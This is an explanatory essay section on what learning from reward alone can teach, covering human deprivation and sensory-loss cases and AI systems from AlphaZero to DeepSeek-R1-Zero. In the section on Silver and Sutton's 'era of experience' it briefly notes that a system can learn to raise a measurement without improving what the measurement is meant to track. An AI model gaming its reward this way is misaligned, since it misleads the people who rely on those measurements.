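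*Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that when the Bucharest children were about 12, those who had gone to foster families responded more normally to rewards and were better at picking up a sequence of movements without instruction. A very poor start in life seems to damage children's ability to learn from reward, which the thought experiment assumes the occupant has.

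These children could see, hear and touch, but they mainly lacked people who talked to them, played with them and cared about them. Foster families changed the food, toys, conversation and affection all at once, so random assignment shows that the whole package helped but not which part. Because the children had sensation, the studies are poor evidence about what happens without it. They are better evidence that sensation alone is not enough for normal development, and the occupant lacks both sensation and company.

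### Helen Keller at the pump

Turing mentioned Keller as a pupil who managed without the usual senses. In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, Rapaport (2007) goes further and calls her "a living counterexample" to part of Searle's view that handling symbols cannot by itself produce understanding.

Helen Keller could see and hear until an illness at 19 months. She had already begun to say "wah-wah" for water, and she kept making that sound after the illness. She always had touch, taste and smell. Before she had a teacher, she invented signs of her own. To suggest looking for eggs, for example, she cupped her hands and put them on the ground, and a friend understood.

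Helen Keller was six when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived. Sullivan gave her a doll and spelled "d-o-l-l" into her palm with finger movements. Keller copied them until she got them right, and remembered being flushed with pleasure and pride. In a letter from the same period, Sullivan described holding out some cake and handing it over only after Keller spelled "c-a-k-e". Keller learned many words this way over the next few weeks, but she later wrote that at first she had not known that she was spelling a word, "or even that words existed".

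For those few weeks, Keller did much the same thing as the occupant of Box 2. She gave the right responses and got real rewards for them, but by her own account none of it meant anything to her. She may have exaggerated, since she wrote many years later and admitted that in her earliest memories "fact and fancy look alike". Still, hers is a rare first-hand report that reward can teach someone to use a symbol correctly without understanding it.

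Keller had been confusing the word for a mug with the words for the milk or water in it. Then Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under the stream from a water pump and spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into the other, and Keller suddenly grasped that everything has a name.

Rapaport explains the change with a theory he calls syntactic semantics. Syntax is about how symbols relate to one another, and semantics is about how they relate to what they stand for. But a person's mind represents things as well as words, so the links between words and things are, inside the mind, links between representations. Keller already had representations of finger-spellings and of the objects she touched every day. At the pump, she began to sort them into names and things with names, and to connect the two. Rapaport argues that a computer could build the same sort of network, and that a large enough network would understand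 language.

By this account, half of Keller's network came from handling objects. Rapaport replies that "more symbols" is all that anyone ever gets, and the occupant's defenders can say the same about the optic nerve. This is a fair answer to Searle, but it helps the occupant less because Keller could compare two streams of signals, one carrying words and the other coming from the things the words were about. The occupant gets pattern A but has no second stream to compare it with. Keller's case shows that a very narrow channel is enough for learning a language if another channel provides something for the language to describe.

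### Learning about a sense one lacks

People born blind also know a lot about how things look. An old explanation is that they memorise what sighted people tell them, so that "elephants are grey" is a fact they can repeat without understanding it. Marina Bedny's research group tested this in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019). They asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to judge the size, height, shape, texture and colour of animals.

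The blind and sighted groups disagreed most about colour and mostly agreed about the other features. Colour was the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they relied on memorised descriptions. The blind participants' answers suggested that they were working out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For instance, they judged bats to have the texture of mammals but the shape of birds.

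*Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), by the same group, found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. They also made similar predictions about invented objects. From talking to other people, the blind participants had apparently learned more about how colour works than about the colours of particular things. This knowledge is closer to understanding than to reciting, and Jackson's Mary could have had much of it before leaving her black-and-white room.

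Many linguists expected touch to be harder to do without. People speak of a tough time or a hard bargain, and on one theory they understand these phrases by drawing on memories of touching things. *Can you describe a sensation without feeling it first?* (Wood, 2023) describes how researchers at the University of Chicago tested this theory with Kim, a woman born without the nerve fibres that sense the body. Kim can't feel touch or sense the position of her limbs, and she can't stand or walk unaided because she has trouble balancing. To find out how hard something is, she hits it against a surface and listens.

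The test had 80 questions, each with a short story and four figures of speech to choose from. In one story, a woman talked the price of a car down by $5,000, and the right answer was "drove a hard bargain". Kim got nearly every question right, whether or not the phrase referred to touch. She did as well as or better than 39 people recruited online and 24 of her friends and relatives.

This is strong evidence that people can use the phrase correctly without ever having felt hardness. It is weaker evidence about the word "hard" itself, because people can learn an idiom as a unit. Lenore Grenoble, one of the researchers, thinks most people learn such phrases through association anyway. The test was also easy enough that a small disadvantage might not have shown up. A conversation outside the test was more revealing. Kim had assumed that grits, a dish of boiled cornmeal, must be gritty until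 her mother told her that they aren't. "My definitions come strictly from what other people have told me," Kim said.

So people can learn a surprising amount about a missing sense from language. But none of these people comes close to being Chalmers's pure thinker. Kim can see and hear, the blind participants could hear and touch, and Keller could touch, taste and smell. All of them also had other people who shared their surroundings and would correct their mistakes, as Kim's mother did. A person may be able to do without any one sense while the others work, but that doesn't mean they could do without all of them at once.

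### What a newborn already has

A learner can lack experience and still have a good deal built in, so using a newborn in the strict version of the thought experiment doesn't ensure that the occupant starts from nothing. Ferrets open their eyes at about a month old, and by then many cells in their visual cortex already respond most strongly to edges at particular angles. This holds even for ferrets kept in the dark from before any light could affect them through their closed eyelids, according to *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence*. Other abilities need experience. The same cells start to respond more to movement in one direction than in another only after the animal has been able to see for a while.

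Human babies also seem to be born with at least a rough expectation, shaped by evolution, about what is worth looking at. In 1991, Mark Johnson and colleagues found that within about an hour of birth, babies turn further to follow a simple drawing of a face than a scrambled version of it. Nobody has had time by then to reward them for looking at faces.

A newborn also has some experience. In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave ten babies less than three days old a rubber teat connected to a tape player. The length of a baby's pauses between bursts of sucking determined whether the machine played its mother's voice or another woman's. Eight of the ten changed their timing in the direction that produced their mother's voice. These babies were about as young as the occupant and learned from reward, but the reward only worked because they recognised the voice, most likely from hearing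 it in the womb. To exclude that kind of experience, the operator would have to isolate the child before birth.

The reward wire also depends on what is built in. A hungry baby doesn't have to learn that being fed is good, because evolution made milk rewarding. To please a newborn, the wire has to stimulate the same system, so it relies on evolved knowledge about what a human needs. In every version of the box, the human who learns from reward already has something built in.

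The experiment would be cruel, and all this would also make its results hard to interpret. If the occupant came to think about rain, inborn ideas about objects and causes might have contributed more than the rewards did. If the occupant only ever learned to press the right lever, the signals might have carried too little information, but the cause could just as easily be a cortex that had deteriorated from disuse, or a childhood in which nobody ever picked them up.

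## What AI systems trained on signals alone have learned

A human newborn would enter the box with too much already in place for anyone to tell what it learned from the rewards. A program can start with far less, often just a large set of random numbers and a rule for adjusting them, and its developers can list every signal it has received. Researchers have built or proposed several systems that come close to Box 2 or Box 3, though none matches either exactly.

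### A pupil with no senses

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), three researchers at Facebook, proposed the closest match to Box 2. Their program, the Learner, has no senses and knows nothing at the start. It takes in a stream of bits and sends out another. A second program, the Teacher, sets it tasks and gives it a reward of 1 or −1. A third, the Environment, describes in words a small world of grass, walls, apples and pears. The Learner doesn't have to discover which of the incoming bits are the reward.

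At first, the Learner would send out random characters. The Teacher would reward it for repeating single characters, then words, then a whole command to the Environment, such as "I move". Without the early stages, the Learner would have as much trouble as the learner searching for a ten-token sentence.

In later lessons, the reward depends on what a command does. An order to move earns nothing if a wall is in the way, so the Learner has to take account of the Environment's replies. The Teacher has the Learner move and look until it sees an apple, and then tells it that this is called "find an apple". Mikolov and colleagues point out that one example is not enough, since the phrase could mean moving and looking twice. Examples of different lengths would rule out that meaning but not the relabelling in the umbrella table, because the Environment is also made of text, and an "apple" could be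 anything the Learner can find and pick up.

These lessons were illustrations, not results. Mikolov and colleagues wanted an environment in which a human could learn without unreasonable difficulty, even in an unfamiliar language, but they evidently meant someone who already spoke another. They also expected reward to become less important once the Learner could read and learn from text on the internet, much as Turing's pupil would learn mostly from orders once it had learned to obey through reward.

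In *CommAI*, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) turned the proposal into a set of tests. In one, the learner receives a rule, "C or D", from the environment and must say whether the string CCCC fits it. They conjectured that the methods of the time would need an astronomical number of examples to solve such tasks.

GoodAI, a company in Prague, held a contest with similar tasks that year. At each step, a competing program received one byte and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and sent one byte back (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017, *General AI Challenge*). No signal marked when one task ended and the next began. Feyereisl and colleagues considered the main tasks simple for "an educated and biased human" but tremendously complex for an unbiased program with few rewards, so they added easier tasks to teach it the basics.

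*Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that more than 500 people registered, but only eight programs reached the evaluation. None finished, and the best came close to completing 25% of the tasks, according to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*. Some spent the whole 24 hours on the first task.

Eight entries in a six-month contest are weak evidence about what reward could teach a better learner. GoodAI had made its evaluation harder with a "scrambler", and for the next round it considered testing people on scrambled tasks too, to remove many of their "human biases". That test would have been a fair imitation of Box 2 with an adult inside.

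Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists Facebook's platform as archived, with its last update in September 2020. Mikolov returned to the Czech Republic that year, and TU Delft's *Uncovering the pioneering journey of Word2Vec and the state of AI science* describes him as building a team to develop a system that could gradually evolve into strong AI. Most of the field had meanwhile adopted the opposite order, training systems on text first and with reward afterwards. A current language model could presumably solve the unscrambled tasks easily, but only because it was trained on so much English and computer code.

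### AlphaZero had more than its rewards

AlphaZero is the usual example of a program that learned from reward alone. Its neural network started with random values, and nobody showed it a human game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It also discovered for itself the 12 openings people play most often.

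It had two advantages over the occupant of Box 2. It saw the whole board, and it knew the rules, so it could work out where any move would lead. Before each move, it used the rules to search through possible continuations. Training then adjusted its network to make this quantity small:

(z − v)² − π · log p

(The full formula has another term, which keeps the network's numbers from growing too large.) In this formula, z is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1), v is the result the network predicted, p lists the probabilities the network gave to the possible moves, and π lists the probabilities after the search. The first part of the formula uses the reward, which AlphaZero received once per game. The second part gives the network a target for every available move in every position. AlphaZero could calculate these targets only because it knew the rules, so the rules gave it much more to learn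 from than the reward did.

A later DeepMind program, MuZero (2020), did not have the rules to use in its search. It had to learn to predict what would follow from its moves, yet it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It was still given the whole board and the legal moves in the current position.

Neither program is much evidence for or against the meaning claim. Pattern A comes from weather that the occupant never encounters, but AlphaZero's board is the game itself, and the pieces don't have to stand for anything outside it. AlphaZero's skill is also narrow. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

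### What prediction teaches before any reward

A language model that has only been pre-trained is the closest thing to an occupant of Box 3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, which learned by predicting about 300 billion tokens of text. It then answered 64% of the questions in a large trivia test without seeing any examples of the task or ever receiving a reward.

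OpenAI later trained versions of GPT-3 on people's preferences between answers. This stage used less than 2% as much computing as pre-training, and people preferred the new model's answers to the old one's about 85% of the time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The extra training made the model much more useful, but almost everything it knew about the world came from predicting text.

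Correct answers alone can't show whether such a model represents the things a text describes or only which words tend to go together. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested this in a world small enough for them to check everything. They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers.

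Researchers trained a language model on 500,000 samples of text. Each sample contained five pairs of grids, showing a robot's world before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. The text never showed the grids in between. After training, the model had to write programs for new pairs of grids, and 92.4% of its programs worked.

The model learned in stages, and it seems to have learned what programs look like before it learned what they do. For the first half of training, only about 10% of its programs worked, and at one point it wrote the same nine commands to pick up a marker whatever the grids showed. In the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but only 25% worked by the end of that quarter. Most of the improvement came in the last quarter.

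Jin and Rinard used probes, which are small programs trained to read particular facts from a larger model's internal activity. These probes were trained to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle at each point in a program the model was still writing. The most powerful probe was about 82% accurate and the simplest about 63%. From halfway through training, probe accuracy rose together with the share of the model's programs that worked.

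The probe could produce this result by itself if the model merely kept a record of the commands it had written, because the probe could learn to follow them and work out where the robot was. Jin and Rinard therefore gave the commands other meanings, such as making "move" mean "turn left", and trained new probes to find the robot's state under those meanings. A record of the commands would be just as useful for working out the new states as the old ones. But the new probes were less accurate, which suggests that the model's activity already reflected what the commands really do.

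This is good evidence that predicting text can teach a model more than which words follow which. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, who had allowed that code containing tests would supply some of the missing information, because every one of Jin and Rinard's samples contained five such tests. Ordinary writing gives a model only the words, but here the grids were also made of symbols, so the model had both the code and what it referred to, as Keller had both the word and the water.

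### Words for smells and movements

If text leaves something out, models trained only on text should do worst on words for what people see, smell and do. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). They had several language models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated on many scales, such as how pleasant each thing is, how strongly people experience it through each sense, and how much they use different parts of the body to deal with it.

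The models agreed with people most on the scales that had little to do with the senses or the body, less on those for the senses, and least on those for movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on scales related to vision, which suggests that the missing input partly explains the lower agreement.

The results resemble those from the blind adults who knew a lot about how colour works but less about which things are which colour. As with Mary and "red", a model's word "flower" could refer to flowers even if the model has no memory of picking one that it could use for the ratings.

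Another study makes the gap look smaller. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical notes, tastes and other sensations. The models' ratings correlated with people's for all six types of sensation. Their colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel, although the models received the colours only as hex codes, which web designers use. GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, had no particular advantage on the visual tasks.

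The two studies are compatible. Søgaard's radio example shows how text can preserve the relations among colours, and judging similarity requires only relations. But people may rarely write down how much they use their hands or feet. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and many newer models learn from images, so the gap for vision may have narrowed.

### What reward adds to a model that has read a great deal

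In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a model already trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens. It skipped the usual step of training on worked solutions and gave the model maths, coding and similar problems. DeepSeek rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format, without scoring the individual steps.

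During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a demanding American school maths contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to recheck its work. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, because the reward did not depend on readability or on keeping to one language.

DeepSeek reports that pre-training took about 2.7 million hours of processor time and the reward stage that followed took about 100,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the starting model sometimes reconsidered its answers before it had received any reward. Reward made this more frequent, but the model had probably learned how to do it through prediction during pre-training.

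Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this generally in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With a single attempt, models trained with reward did better than the base models they started from. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models usually overtook them. On one set of science and maths problems, a large base model led its reward-trained version by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts.

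Reward training can raise a model's average score while removing its ability to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, an average of 16%. Reward training then raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so the average rises to 45%. But given 256 attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving the second problem at least once (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶), while the trained model will never solve it.

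In this test, a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. They found that, by this measure, a model trained with reward stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to very hard problems and found valid ones, so guessing can't explain their whole result. Part of the disagreement is about how far to trust these checks of the reasoning.

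### Rewards with no information in them

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward, including some that should have taught it nothing. The table gives the gain from each reward on a standard maths test.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
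| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since rewards were random | 21.4 |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something else. Shao and colleagues traced it to the training method's limit on how far each update can move the model. With random rewards, this limit happened to favour responses that the model was already likely to give. Qwen often works through a problem by writing computer code that it never runs, which usually helps it reach the right answer. During training, the share of responses that did this rose from 65% to more than 90%. The same false rewards often failed to improve models from other families, which didn't have this habit.

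Part of the gain may come from memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave the same model the first 60% of each problem from the same test. It completed the rest word for word more than half the time, so it had probably seen many of the problems in pre-training. When they switched to newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance.

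So correct rewards do matter, but we can't assume that rewards taught a model the subject just because it improved after receiving them. Similarly, an adult in the box might do better after a few rewards simply because they had settled on a strategy they already knew.

### When reward does produce something new

The best evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in maths, coding, science, logic and following instructions. On some kinds of puzzle, the original model failed every attempt, while the trained model solved most of the puzzles. The largest gains tended to come where the original model had been weakest. When a model fails a problem hundreds of times and later solves it regularly, it is hard to argue that reward only made an existing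 ability more reliable.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reward can teach a model a new ability by getting it to combine skills it already has. The researchers taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time, and then rewarded it for solving problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two, which it had never practised. A model trained to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not gain this ability.

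Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) investigated why studies of this question disagree. They pre-trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. Training on reward extended a model's abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for it, and did much less when they were already easy or far too hard. A model could apply its reasoning in a new setting if pre-training had included at least a little material from that setting, but not if it had included almost none. This could explain much of the disagreement, since most researchers start from commercial models and can't be sure what was in their training data.

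Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, used theory to ask why a learner would come to "think", meaning to do something that earns no reward and changes nothing outside the learner. A perfect learner would never think, because it would already know what to do and thinking would only delay the reward.

Reward can teach an imperfect learner to think before acting only if the learner already contains a better way of acting that the thought would bring out. Suppose that thinking delays a reward by one step, which multiplies its value by 0.9, and that the learner's best action without thinking is worth 0.4. If the thought would switch the learner to a way of acting worth 0.6, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and reward will favour it. If the thought would change nothing, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and reward will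 discourage it.

An experiment tested the idea on a five-by-five grid. During pre-training, a learner imitated an agent that either output "A" and headed for the bottom right corner or output "B" and headed for the top left. The letters had no effect on the grid. After pre-training, the learner had to visit the bottom right corner and then the top left, and it earned a single reward for completing both trips. It soon learned to output "A", make the first trip, output "B" and make the second. A pre-trained learner that couldn't output letters took much longer. Learners without pre-training never learned the task, whether or not they could output letters.

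Hanna and Corrado chose two skills that were exactly the halves of the final task, so this is more of a demonstration than a test. They also asked 11 language models to add up five four-digit numbers. Given only the question, none got more than about 7% right, but with the working written out, they scored between 28.5% and 96.1%. The researchers supplied that working, which was correct, so the models had only one addition left to do. The result shows that good working helps a model, but not that a model could have produced it.

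Learning from scratch sometimes works. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, a program that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. A player must first gather wood, make tools and dig for iron, and the program got a small reward at each of 12 milestones. It also learned to predict what it would see next and how its actions would change that. When the researchers removed parts of its training signal, they found that it depended mostly on predicting what it saw and much less on predicting reward. Burfoot had suggested this division of labour between prediction and reward in 2011. Dreamer did both kinds of learning at the same time, so pre-training is evidently not the only way to provide what learning from reward requires.

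### The "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems rely too much on human text and should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Human writing, they say, contains only what people already know, and its most useful parts are running out. They point out that a system that had learned to imitate the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that only contact with the world could have shown it that this was wrong.

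Silver and Sutton also want rewards to be based on measured results. When a person judges an answer before anyone acts on it, the system learns what people expect to work. A health assistant's reward could instead depend on heart rate and sleep, and a tutor's on exam results. People could still give feedback, but about outcomes, such as whether a cake tasted good rather than whether the recipe sounded promising. This would help with the difficulty Coelho Mollo and Millière face when human judges share a mistaken belief. It would not remove the "left pays" problem, since a system can learn to raise a measurement without improving what it is supposed to measure.

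"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as one of its main examples. This DeepMind program, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then produced 100 million more, while a proof checker determined which were valid. The checker is an excellent source of reward because nobody has to judge whether a proof looks convincing. But before any of this, AlphaProof was pre-trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, so it doesn't show experience replacing pre-training.

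Later work of this kind also usually starts with a pre-trained model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a model invent its own coding problems and run code to check its answers. They describe the method as using no outside data, which is true of the reward stage, but the model had already been pre-trained. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), Kai Zhang and colleagues let language models try actions in eight simulated environments and learn from the consequences, including by predicting them, without any reward. These models did better than ones that had only imitated experts.

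Sutton himself may not want to do without other kinds of training. At a public discussion in Prague in 2024, he called learning from prepared examples very limiting, because somebody has to select them. But he and Mikolov agreed that it might still be a necessary part of any reinforcement learning system, according to *Tomáš Mikolov in a conversation with Rich Sutton*.

In a 2025 interview, Sutton said that AI researchers should pay more attention to how animals learn, since squirrels don't go to school. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that animals are a poor example of learning from scratch, because a zebra can run within hours of being born, which it could not have learned from reward in its own lifetime. He described pre-training as a crude substitute for evolution. Mikolov and colleagues had noted the same difficulty ten years earlier, writing that their Learner would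 have to catch up on the history of the human species as well as on a child's development.
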